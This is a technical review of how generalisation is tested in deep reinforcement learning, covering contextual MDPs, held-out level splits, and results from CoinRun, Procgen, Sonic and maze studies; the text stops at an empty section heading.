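# Testing generalisation in deep reinforcement learning by transfer to new tasks: i.i.d. task splits, changed rewards and hidden dynamics

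## Training tasks, test tasks and what varies between them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. A network that does well on the task it practised may do badly on a slightly different one. To measure this, researchers usually train the network on some tasks and score it on others. The meaning of the score depends on how the test tasks differ from the training tasks. For example, a network trained to drive in a racing simulator might be tested on a new track, with a heavier car or with a new objective. Success on the new track is poor evidence that the network can handle the heavier car.

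### One game, many levels

In a platform game, for example, a character might start at the left edge of a level and have to reach a coin at the right edge, jumping over gaps and dodging enemies. The agent is the program that controls the character. The state is everything about the game at one instant that affects what happens next, including the positions and velocities of the character, the platforms and the enemies. At each step the agent picks an action, such as left, right or jump. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, based on the current state and the action, so the strength of gravity is part of it. The reward function gives 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. An episode is one attempt at the level, which ends when the character reaches the coin, dies or runs out of time.

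A Markov decision process (MDP), written $M = (S, A, R, T, p)$, consists of states, actions, a reward function, a transition function and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Often the agent does not observe the whole state. In a video game, for example, an enemy may be waiting beyond the edge of the screen, and the agent receives only the picture on the screen as its observation. The process is then a partially observable MDP.

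A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the picture and puts out a probability for each button. The return of an episode is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a coin worth 10 points adds about 3.7 to the return if the agent picks it up after 100 steps, so a faster route to the coin gives a higher return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over the randomness in the game and in the policy.

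### Why the training score is not enough

For years, researchers normally evaluated a deep reinforcement learning agent by reporting its return in the environment where it had trained. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) described this as customary in the most common benchmarks. The two dominant ones were a collection of Atari 2600 video games and a set of simulated robots in the physics engine MuJoCo. Most papers in the field still compare algorithms in simulators such as these, according to *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026).

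Now suppose the platform game has a single level and its enemies always move the same way. An agent could collect the coin by pressing a memorised sequence of buttons without looking at the screen, and earn the same return as an agent that looks at each gap and times the jump.

The Atari console had no source of randomness, so a given sequence of actions always led to the same outcome, and a high score did not show whether an agent had memorised a sequence or learned to respond to the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one so far. On Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, while DQN, a deep learning agent that works from the screen, averaged 3,501. The researchers then added "sticky actions", which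 make the game repeat the previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25 at each step. The Brute's average fell to 308 points and DQN's only to 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute beat DQN by 1,432 points to 673 without sticky actions but lost by 148 to 687 with them. On the other three games in the comparison, the Brute lost to DQN even without sticky actions.

The MuJoCo robots have a similar problem. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) drove the joints of five simulated robots with simple oscillators that ignore the robot's state. With about a dozen adjustable numbers, the oscillators performed about as well as PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, but worse than SAC, which did best. On a real four-legged robot, however, the oscillators were faster than SAC. Their speed fell from 0.55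 metres per second in simulation to 0.36, while SAC's fell from 0.81 to 0.04.

Sticky actions break a memorised sequence, but an agent can still score well by relying on subtler shortcuts. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to infer the ball's height from that paddle's position. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents trained with sticky actions on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. One variant of Pong freezes the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent. In variants of other games, cars stand still or deadly enemies disappear. Every type of agent they tested performed worse over the whole set of variants than on the original games, while people in a study with 128 participants coped far better with such changes.

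The training score is still useful to someone who wants the best controller for one particular simulated plant, or the strongest possible Go player. Vandergrift and colleagues treat solving a single problem like this as a legitimate aim. The difficulty arises when people use a score from one environment as evidence about others.

### Families of tasks

Testing on other tasks requires a precise definition of a family of tasks, usually a contextual MDP. In the version in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), every state has two parts, $(s', c)$. The first part, $s'$, changes from step to step. The second part, $c$, is the context, which is a seed, an identifier or a list of parameters that determines which task the agent faces. The context is drawn from a distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode and stays fixed until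 the episode ends. Fixing $c$ leaves an ordinary MDP, which is one task. In the platform game, a task is one level and the contextual MDP is the whole game.

All tasks in the family share the same actions. The context can change four other things:

- the start state, which covers the layout of the level as well as the place where the character stands;
- the dynamics, such as the strength of gravity or the grip of the ground;
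- the reward, for instance when a gem pays instead of the coin;
- the observations, such as the colours of the background or the angle of the camera.

Of the 55 benchmark environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 varied the state and 29 the observations, but only 20 varied the reward and 19 the dynamics. This is partly because rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a physics engine with adjustable laws, and changing the reward also requires some way of indicating the new goal to the agent.

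Contexts come in two styles. In procedural generation, the context is a random seed, which an algorithm uses to build the level. CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built, and its successor suite Procgen both use this method. Seeds give a practically endless supply of levels but little control, because the experimenter can't widen the gaps in a particular level while keeping the rest of it the same. In a controllable environment, the context is a list of meaningful numbers, such as gap width and gravity, and the experimenter sets each of them.

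Randomness within a level, such as sticky actions, makes each attempt turn out differently but does not change the task, so Kirk and colleagues do not count the seed behind it as a context. A context is usually required to stay fixed during an episode. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, argues for loosening this rule to include quantities such as battery charge, which drift during an episode because of the agent's actions. The standard tests and the definitions below keep the context fixed.

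### Expected return and the generalisation gap

An experimenter picks a set of training contexts, $C_{\text{train}}$, and a set of test contexts, $C_{\text{test}}$. Write $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the single task with context $c$. The expected return over a set $C$ is the average across its tasks, weighted by how often each one comes up:

$$J(\pi, C) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c \mid c \in C)}\big[J_c(\pi)\big]$$

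The notation $p(c \mid c \in C)$ means the original context distribution, cut down to the set $C$ and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The agent may practise only on $C_{\text{train}}$. The quantity that matters in the end is $J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, C_{\text{test}})$$

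Suppose an agent collects the 10-point coin on 96% of its training levels and 71% of the test levels. Without discounting, its mean returns are 9.6 and 7.1, so the gap between them is 2.5. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero, so a small gap does not prove skill. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside the test return.

### What the agent may use at test time

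The formula does not specify what the agent may do with a test task before it is scored. In zero-shot evaluation, the agent's weights are fixed after training, and it is scored from its first episode on each test task. Cobbe and colleagues evaluated CoinRun agents this way. Test-time adaptation instead uses data from the test task to update the agent, or its estimate of the task, before or during scoring. An earlier benchmark, built on levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog, allowed up to a million time steps of fine-tuning at test time. Scores from the two procedures are not comparable, because an agent that would fail zero-shot may succeed after a million steps of practice.

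Zero-shot evaluation excludes extra episodes and changes to the weights, but it allows a policy with memory to adapt within an episode. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to drive many different cars in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. During training, the agent had access to facts about each car, such as its mass. At test time it had only its current observations and a record of its recent observations and actions, from which one part of the network estimated what kind of car it was driving. The agent adapts to the car without practice laps or changes to its weights, so the evaluation still counts as zero-shot.

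The driving agent needed its memory because the context was unobserved. A context is observed when the agent's input includes it, and unobserved otherwise. In the platform game the seed never appears on the screen, although much of what it determines does. A change in gravity is harder to detect, since the opening picture looks the same and only the first jump gives it away. (A hidden-parameter MDP is a family of tasks in which an unseen number of this sort controls the dynamics.)

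In a small example from Biedenkapp, the context is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally likely, a policy with neither memory nor access to the context averages 0.5 per step whatever it does, while a policy with access to the context gets 1 every time. An agent with memory can make up most of the difference if it has access to its rewards, because the first action and reward reveal the context and every later choice can be correct. A low test score on a task like this may reflect missing information rather than poor learning.

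Showing the agent the context does not always solve the problem. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly, so map-reading earns more reward in training and the robot learns to rely on it. A new zoo's map also marks the right enclosure, but if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would have been the better policy. Formally, nothing is hidden from the robot, but if it has trained in only a few zoos, it is in much the same position as if the otters' location were hidden.

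The same team built a version they could run, in which an agent guesses the label of a picture of clothing and loses a point for every wrong guess until it gets the label right. On unfamiliar pictures, a DQN agent kept giving the same wrong answer. A variant that worked through the labels by elimination did equally well in training and better on the test pictures. The best behaviour on the training tasks can therefore differ from the best behaviour on new tasks, even when both sets of tasks come from the same distribution.

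### Unseen tasks and unseen distributions

Papers often use "out-of-distribution" generalisation for two different experiments: testing on new tasks from the training distribution, and testing on tasks from a different distribution. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) defines the term as a difference between training and evaluation conditions and cites the CoinRun study as an example, although Cobbe and colleagues drew that study's training and test levels from the same distribution.

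The platform game makes the difference plain. Suppose that the level generator picks gap widths between two and five tiles, and that the agent trains on 200 levels from it. Consider three tests:

- Fresh seeds from the same generator. Every test level is new to the agent, but the distribution is the old one. This is an i.i.d. task split (independent and identically distributed).
- A generator reset to make gaps of six to eight tiles. The levels are new and so is the distribution. This is an out-of-distribution split.
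- The same 200 training levels, with the ten hardest coming up nine times out of ten. The distribution has changed, although no level is new. The agent's mean return can drop without any change in how it plays any one level.

An unseen task can therefore occur without an unseen distribution, and vice versa. If the agent fails on fresh seeds, training on more levels from the same generator should help. More levels may not help if it fails on the wide gaps, because that generator never produces a gap of six tiles.

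Much of the confusion arises because "training distribution" can mean either the 200 levels the agent trained on or the generator that produced them. Under the first meaning, every level outside the 200 is out of distribution, so the term no longer distinguishes between new levels from the same generator and levels from another source. The second meaning is the useful one here. It has long been standard in supervised learning, where a randomly held-out photograph is not called out of distribution merely because it was not in the training set.

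Grooten and colleagues' formal definition requires only that the training and test contexts do not overlap. A random hold-out of cars would meet it without leaving the training distribution, so the details of an experiment matter more than its label. Both of their experiments test beyond the training distribution. In one, they ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their features were and held out the most unusual 20%. In the other, they trained with a car's engine power and mass between 75% and 125% of the standard values and tested from 50% to 150%. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by naming three sets of contexts: one for training, one for evaluation inside the training distribution and one for evaluation outside it.

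Even within one distribution, some unseen tasks are less new than others, because the agent could have reached their starting points during training. In the platform game, a start halfway along a familiar level would be one such task. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a small four-room grid world and distinguished unseen starting points that were reachable during training from those that were not. Agents that explored more in training did better on both kinds.

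"Zero-shot" also has two meanings. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the dynamics fixed and changes only the reward function at test time, whereas in the survey by Kirk and colleagues the context may change any of the four parts. Wibowo and colleagues stress that "out-of-distribution", even when used correctly, does not indicate which part of the task has changed. A clear description of a test therefore has to state where the test tasks come from, which part changes, and what information the agent receives. One experiment can belong in two rows of the table below because, for example, new gravity values may come from within the training range or beyond it.

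| Kind of test | What changes from training to test | What the agent receives at test time | In the platform game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the training environment | Nothing | The usual screen | The same level again |
| I.i.d. task split | The seed, with the same generator | The usual screen, without the seed | Fresh levels with gaps of two to five tiles |
| Out-of-distribution split | The range or mix of some factor | The usual screen, sometimes with the factor's value | Gaps of six to eight tiles |
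| Changed reward | The reward function | Usually the new goal or reward function | A gem pays instead of the coin, and an icon shows the gem |
| Hidden change in dynamics | A factor such as gravity or mass | The usual screen, without the factor | Stronger gravity behind an identical opening picture |

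## Held-out levels from the same generator

An i.i.d. task split tests an agent on new levels from the same generator that produced its training levels. The agent's average score on the new levels is therefore an unbiased estimate of its average score across all the levels the generator can produce.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of test levels. If an agent solves a fraction $q$ of all the levels the generator can make, its score on $n$ random ones has a standard error of

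$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

For an agent that solves 70% of levels, the standard error of the measured success rate is 4.6 percentage points with 100 test levels and about half a point with 10,000. Held-out test sets were already routine in supervised learning, and several groups adopted them in deep reinforcement learning in 2018.

### Sonic levels and small mazes

Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, assembled 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and set 11 aside for testing. Human designers made the levels, so there was no generator to produce more. The team picked the test levels at random from zones with at least two levels. Levels in the same zone share textures and objects, so most of the test levels looked familiar but had new layouts.

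An agent earned up to 9,000 points for the distance it covered towards the end of a level, and up to 1,000 more for finishing quickly. It could practise on the 47 training levels without limit. It then played each test level for a million time steps, about 18 hours of game time, and could keep learning as it played. Its score was its average points per episode over all those steps, so early failures lowered it.

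Training first on all 47 training levels raised PPO's average score on the test levels from 1,489 points to 3,128. But Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, reached 2,749 from scratch, and four people averaged 7,438 over an hour on each test level, after two hours of practice on the training levels. During joint training, PPO's zero-shot score mostly levelled off after the first few million steps. After about 50 million steps, PPO kept improving on the training levels with no further benefit on the test levels.

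These scores are hard to interpret because the agent gets a million steps of practice, so a high score can reflect skills it already had or fast learning during those steps. Nichol and colleagues also warned that mastering a Sonic level takes some memorisation, so an algorithm that memorises quickly could do well on their benchmark and badly elsewhere.

In the same month, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a generator, which let them choose the number of levels. Their agent moves through a grid maze, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones, for at most 2.1 points per maze. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes. In the simplest type of maze, agents with a convolutional network (the usual kind for images) earned the full 2.1 points in training every time, but their scores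 on new mazes depended on how many mazes they had trained on. The three best agents averaged −0.1 points on new mazes after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

The team then randomised the rewards in the training mazes to find out how much an agent could memorise. Each object's reward changed sign with probability one half, and the maze's seed fixed the outcome, so the rewards were the same whenever that maze came up again. An agent can earn points in such a maze only by recognising it and recalling which objects give positive rewards. With 1,000 of these mazes, agents still averaged 2.0 points in training, but they averaged −0.1 on ordinary test mazes. With 10,000, the training score fell to 1.2, still far above the negative score an untrained agent would get.

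The type of network also affected generalisation. Fully connected and convolutional networks both earned 2.1 points on 100 ordinary training mazes, but on new mazes the fully connected network earned 0.9 and the convolutional network 1.2. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so what it learns about an object in one place carries over to other places. This suits mazes where an object has the same value everywhere. A larger convolutional network memorised random rewards better than the fully connected one and still did better on new ordinary mazes, so a large capacity for memorising did not by itself lead to poor generalisation.

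Zhang and colleagues also tried the remedies researchers had been using on Atari games. Adding random starting positions during training improved test scores a little, but agents still fitted the random rewards almost perfectly. Adding sticky actions, alone or with random starts, gave very similar results. They then took agents trained without either remedy and tested them on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starts or both. Scores stayed high, even for agents that failed on new mazes. At every level of stickiness they tried, an agent trained on 10 mazes scored almost the same as one trained on 10,000.

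Unlike the Brute, a neural network uses the screen to choose its actions. If a repeated action moves it one cell too far, it is still in a maze from its training and continues from the new position. Randomly repeating actions therefore detects agents that ignore the screen, but detecting an agent that has memorised the mazes requires new mazes.

### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun so that existing algorithms could master it with enough levels and training. Poor results on new levels would then point to a shortage of training levels rather than an impossible game. The generator takes a seed and first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences later choices, such as the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. The agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character, with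 two small squares in the corner showing its velocity. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

The experiment went as follows:

1. The team drew eight training sets, the smallest with 100 levels and the largest with 16,000. A ninth agent had an unbounded supply, with a new random seed for every episode.
2. Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps, whatever the size of its training set. At the start of each episode it received a random level from its set.
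3. The team then fixed the weights and scored each agent on training levels and on new levels, averaging over 10,000 episodes for each figure.
4. They repeated all this five times, with new training sets each time.

The agent with the unbounded supply trained on about two million different levels. There are $2^{32}$ seeds, or about 4.3 billion, so it was very unlikely to have trained on any given test level. It played about two million episodes in 256 million steps, so an episode lasted about 128 steps on average. At that rate, an agent with 500 training levels played each of them about 4,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 played each about 125 times.

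The team ran the experiment with two networks. Nature-CNN, which DeepMind had used for Atari games, is small and has three convolutional layers. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and has residual connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer and make deep networks easier to train. The table gives the percentage of levels on which each agent collected the coin.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
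|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unbounded | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new levels, and the better network had no advantage. With 500, it scored almost ten points higher on new levels, but the training scores differed by little more than one point and so gave little reason to prefer it.

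Between 100 training levels and the unbounded supply, Nature-CNN's test score rose by 23 points and its training score fell by almost nine, closing the gap between them. Even with unlimited levels, the agent failed on one level in ten. It did about equally badly on the levels it trained on, so the remaining failures reflect the limits of the network or of the training, not a generalisation gap. IMPALA-CNN removed most of these failures.

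Cobbe and colleagues advised against relying on learning curves from agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, even though every level is new to the agent. Well-chosen settings for the learning algorithm can speed up training without making the agent any better at generalising from a limited set of levels, and this difference shows only when the training set is fixed.

### What narrowed the gap in CoinRun

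The team next fixed the training set at 500 levels and tried methods that supervised learning uses against overfitting, with IMPALA-CNN as the network:

- L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, clearly reduced the gap. A penalty coefficient of $10^{-4}$ worked best.
- Dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training, helped less. The best rate was 10%, and training took longer to converge.
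- Data augmentation gave a boost on new levels. The team covered random rectangles of each picture with random colours, so the agent couldn't rely on any one patch of the background.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer using statistics of the current batch of data, also gave a significant boost.

An agent trained with L2 regularisation, augmentation and batch normalisation together did only slightly better on new levels than an agent trained with only one of them. This suggests that the methods largely address the same weakness.

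Adding randomness during training had a larger effect than any of these. In one version, a random action replaced the agent's choice with a small probability at each step. In another, the team raised PPO's entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over several actions. Both improved the test score by a similar amount. These runs lasted 512 million steps, twice as long as those with L2 regularisation, so the comparison between methods is not exact. The team had little success combining either version with the other methods and did not know why.

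This result can be reconciled with the maze study, where randomness had little effect. Zhang and colleagues showed that randomness did not stop agents from memorising or reveal which agents had memorised. Training with it may still improve an agent's performance on new levels, as the small gain from random starts in the mazes suggested. The games also differ, and Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary a great deal between environments.

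### Harder games need more levels

The same study included two other games that require memory, so the team added a recurrent layer to IMPALA-CNN, which lets the network carry information from one step to the next. In RandomMazes, the agent has to find the goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide, and it sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it. With 1,000 training mazes, it solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones. With 16,000, it solved 99% and 87%. In CoinRun, the gap between training and new levels had almost disappeared at 16,000 training levels, but RandomMazes needed 64,000 mazes to reach 98% on new ones.

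A larger maze has a huge number of possible layouts, and the agent has to remember where it has been. The team did not establish which of these made the mazes so hard. They suspected that the recurrent layer generalised poorly, and they left other designs to later work.

In CoinRun-Platforms, the other game, coins are scattered over a larger level, and the agent earns one point for each coin and nine more for collecting them all. Agents trained for two billion steps. With 100 training levels, they averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 1,600, the training score fell to 10.4 and the test score rose to 8.9, much as one would expect from supervised learning. Adding more levels beyond that raised both the training and test scores, to about 15 with 409,600 levels and 16 with an unbounded supply.

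### Procgen

Three games of one style are a narrow basis for general conclusions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen. Its version of CoinRun omits the velocity squares, which makes the game significantly harder, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. The other games include StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter; BigFish, in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish; Heist, in which the player collects keys to reach a gem behind coloured locks; and Maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese. The seed determines the layout, the pictures for objects and backgrounds, and where and when things appear. A game's rules and rewards mostly stay the same from level to level, although in BossFight the seed also sets the boss's health.

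Every game has an easy and a hard setting, which changes the whole distribution of levels. The recommended test uses one of two protocols:

| | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Computing time per game on a graphics processor | About 24 hours | About 3 hours |
| Test levels | The full distribution, zero-shot | The full distribution, zero-shot |

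The full distribution includes the training levels, but it contains so many levels that they make up a negligible share. The team chose 500 training levels because generalisation was just beginning to take effect at about that number in their experiments. With far fewer levels, every method would fail, and with far more, the generalisation gap would disappear.

Points mean different things in different games, so the benchmark rescales them before averaging:

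$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

$R$ is the agent's mean return in one game, and $R_{\min}$ is the return of an agent trained with its observations blanked out. For most games, $R_{\max}$ is either the highest possible return or the highest achievable return averaged over many levels. A practical maximum was hard to work out for StarPilot and FruitBot, so the team used the return of a PPO agent after eight billion steps. A normalised return of 0 therefore corresponds roughly to playing blind, and 1 to playing almost perfectly.

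The constants depend on the difficulty setting. In StarPilot they are 2.5 and 64 on easy, and 1.5 and 35 on hard, so an agent that averages 20 points has a normalised return of 0.28 on easy and 0.55 on hard.

The team then repeated the level-count experiment on all 16 games, training PPO agents for 200 million steps on the hard setting with sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, which confirmed that CoinRun is not a special case. The number of levels needed to close the gap between training and test performance varied by game, with some needing as many as 10,000.

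Another experiment imitated the way researchers train agents on Atari games. The agent always began on the same level. After completing it, the agent moved on to a fixed second level, then a third, and any failure ended the episode and sent it back to the start. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, though they rarely got past the twentieth. Training scores improved steadily, but when the team put the levels in random order, test performance showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game as a whole.

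The team trained IMPALA-CNN in its standard form and with two and four times as many channels per layer, which gives about 4 and 16 times as many weights. Each increase in size made the network learn faster on the full distribution and raised its test score after training on 500 levels. The small Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. A simple account of overfitting would predict that larger networks do worse on test levels, since they can memorise more. An enlarged IMPALA-CNN had also done better than the standard one in CoinRun, with diminishing returns beyond that size.

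### Why training scores can rise with more levels

In supervised learning, a network usually fits a small training set better than a large one. In many Procgen games, adding training levels lowered training scores at first, but beyond a certain number of levels it raised them, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum. A reinforcement learning agent has to find rewards before it can learn from them, and on a hard level an untrained agent acting more or less at random may never reach the coin. A large set of levels contains some in which the coin is close by and the path is safe. The agent can learn to jump and dodge on these levels, then use those skills to get far enough on harder ones to collect its first rewards there. This works only if skills carry over from one training level to another, which is itself a form of generalisation.

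Results from training on a single level support the curriculum explanation. For each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, the team trained PPO on only one difficult level, and its mean return was zero after 200 million steps. A standard agent trained on a varied set of levels makes progress in the same games. However, the team chose these levels for their difficulty and did not vary the number of easy levels while holding everything else fixed, so the curriculum explanation remains an interpretation of the curves.

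The gap between training and held-out scores is hard to interpret on its own. In some Procgen games it was small only because agents did poorly even on their training levels. Adding training levels may raise both scores, and the gap can widen or narrow depending on which rises faster.

### Procgen scores in 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, most often with the easy protocol, which takes less compute. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained agents on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps and used the original normalisation. On unseen levels, PPO had a mean normalised return of 0.33, while their method, a more stable relative of DQN, reached 0.40. The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, was 0.27 for PPO and 0.39 for their method. The largest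 gains came in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish and StarPilot. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult.

Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, also trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs per method. Their network learns to ignore most connections between parts of the picture, on the theory that an agent dodging a ball needs to look only at its surroundings. The table compares it with a standard PPO agent on six of their ten games. The constants are those for Procgen's easy setting.

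| Game | $R_{\min}$ to $R_{\max}$ | PPO, training | PPO, test | Sparse attention, training | Sparse attention, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 2.5 to 64 | 44.68 | 42.56 | 48.61 | 46.38 |
| CoinRun | 5 to 10 | 9.78 | 8.92 | 9.51 | 8.84 |
| BigFish | 1 to 40 | 9.73 | 2.35 | 26.51 | 21.61 |
| Leaper | 3 to 10 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 9.75 | 9.11 |
| Heist | 3.5 to 10 | 7.41 | 1.98 | 8.36 | 4.12 |
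| Maze | 5 to 10 | 9.26 | 4.69 | 9.77 | 5.41 |

With those constants, the mean normalised test return over all ten games is about 0.29 for PPO and 0.57 for sparse attention, compared with 0.59 and 0.80 in training. The improvement is large but uneven. Sparse attention multiplied the test score by nine in BigFish, but in CoinRun PPO was already as good. In Leaper, PPO's training and test scores differed by only 0.4 points because it had hardly learned the game.

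Generalisation failed most clearly in Maze. Both agents solved more than nine in ten of their training mazes. On new mazes, sparse attention averaged 5.41 points, barely above the 5 points an agent can earn without seeing the maze, and PPO scored below 5. This fits the earlier result for RandomMazes, where even 1,000 training mazes were far too few. Horsch and colleagues expected sparse attention to help little in Maze, since solving a maze requires information from nearly the whole picture.

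The 0.57 and the 0.40 of Chen and colleagues are not directly comparable. The steps and the number of training levels match, but the first figure covers ten games and the second summarises the suite. The test sets also differ, as Horsch and colleagues scored their agents on 100 held-out levels. If an agent solves 90% of all CoinRun levels, its result on a random hundred will typically be off by about three percentage points by chance, whereas the two networks differ by less than one point on CoinRun. The two PPO baselines are at least similar, at 0.33 and 0.29.

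Other recent Procgen scores are less comparable than they look. In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) reported a test return 52% higher than that of an earlier agent of the same family. A relative gain does not correspond to a particular normalised score. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) uses the hard protocol, with 500 levels, on four games.

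*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) uses all 16 Procgen games, with half of the levels from the easy setting and half from the hard one, and evaluates agents on the same 200 levels they trained on. A short description that gave only the 16 games, 200 levels and 25 million steps could be mistaken for the easy protocol. The paper also divides each return by that of its own baseline. These choices are reasonable for its purpose of comparing how well two algorithms learn, but the scores do not measure performance on new levels. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that the rule for choosing actions at test time can change a score considerably, even with identical levels and steps.

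### How many levels an agent needs

An i.i.d. split is well suited to measuring how many levels an agent must train on before it can handle the generator's whole distribution. With IMPALA-CNN, CoinRun took about 4,000 levels to bring the gap between training and test performance below two points. RandomMazes took 64,000, with a recurrent layer added to the network. In the simplest grid mazes of Zhang and colleagues, 1,000 were almost enough. The Sonic benchmark has only 47 training levels, far fewer than any of these, which helps to explain why agents transferred so little there.

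The number of training levels needed to generalise depends on both the agent and the game. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN did better on new levels after training on 500 levels than Nature-CNN did after training on 4,000. With 2,000 training levels, IMPALA-CNN solved 90.9% of new ones, slightly more than Nature-CNN solved after training on unlimited levels. The 200-level protocol tests only one training-set size. A method that raises the score at that size probably also reduces the number of levels an agent needs, but measuring the reduction would require further runs with larger training sets.

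The result also holds only for the generator's own mix of levels. CoinRun's three difficulties are equally common, so an agent that failed every level of the highest difficulty could still solve two thirds of all levels. The average would not show that the failures were concentrated there, and because a seed doesn't describe its level's features, it would be hard to trace the failures to wide gaps or moving enemies. More test levels would make the average more precise but would not solve this problem.

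Testing on fresh seeds also cannot distinguish two behaviours that earn the same return on every level the generator makes. CoinRun's coin always lies at the far right, so an agent that looks for the coin and an agent that just heads right would both do well on any number of new levels. The difference would appear only in a modified game with the coin somewhere else.

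## What a generalisation gap measures

An agent that scores almost as well on new levels as on its training levels appears to have learned the game and not just the levels. The inference from a small gap to good generalisation needs four premises:

1. The training score is high. An agent that fails everywhere also has a small gap.
2. The chance score is low. If random play already earns most of the points, an agent has little to lose on new tasks.
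3. The training and test tasks are equally hard. Easier test tasks can hide a loss of skill.
4. The agent chooses its actions in the same way on both sets of tasks.

Keshari tested how far ordinary Procgen results meet these conditions, using PPO agents in eight games. Keshari trained six agents per game, three with each of two network designs. Each agent trained on 200 easy levels for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number. Keshari then scored every finished agent on its training levels and on 100 held-out levels, with 384 episodes per set. The random floor is the average return of a random player that picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability, measured on the same levels with the same procedure.

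Agents can have a small generalisation gap and still perform poorly on the levels they trained on. In CoinRun, agents averaged 5.74 points on training levels and 5.72 on new ones, a gap of 0.02. Solving a level by collecting its coin earns 10 points, so they solved only 57% of levels in either set. Random play solved about 30%, and an agent trained with a blank screen solved about half.

### Equal gaps with different chance scores

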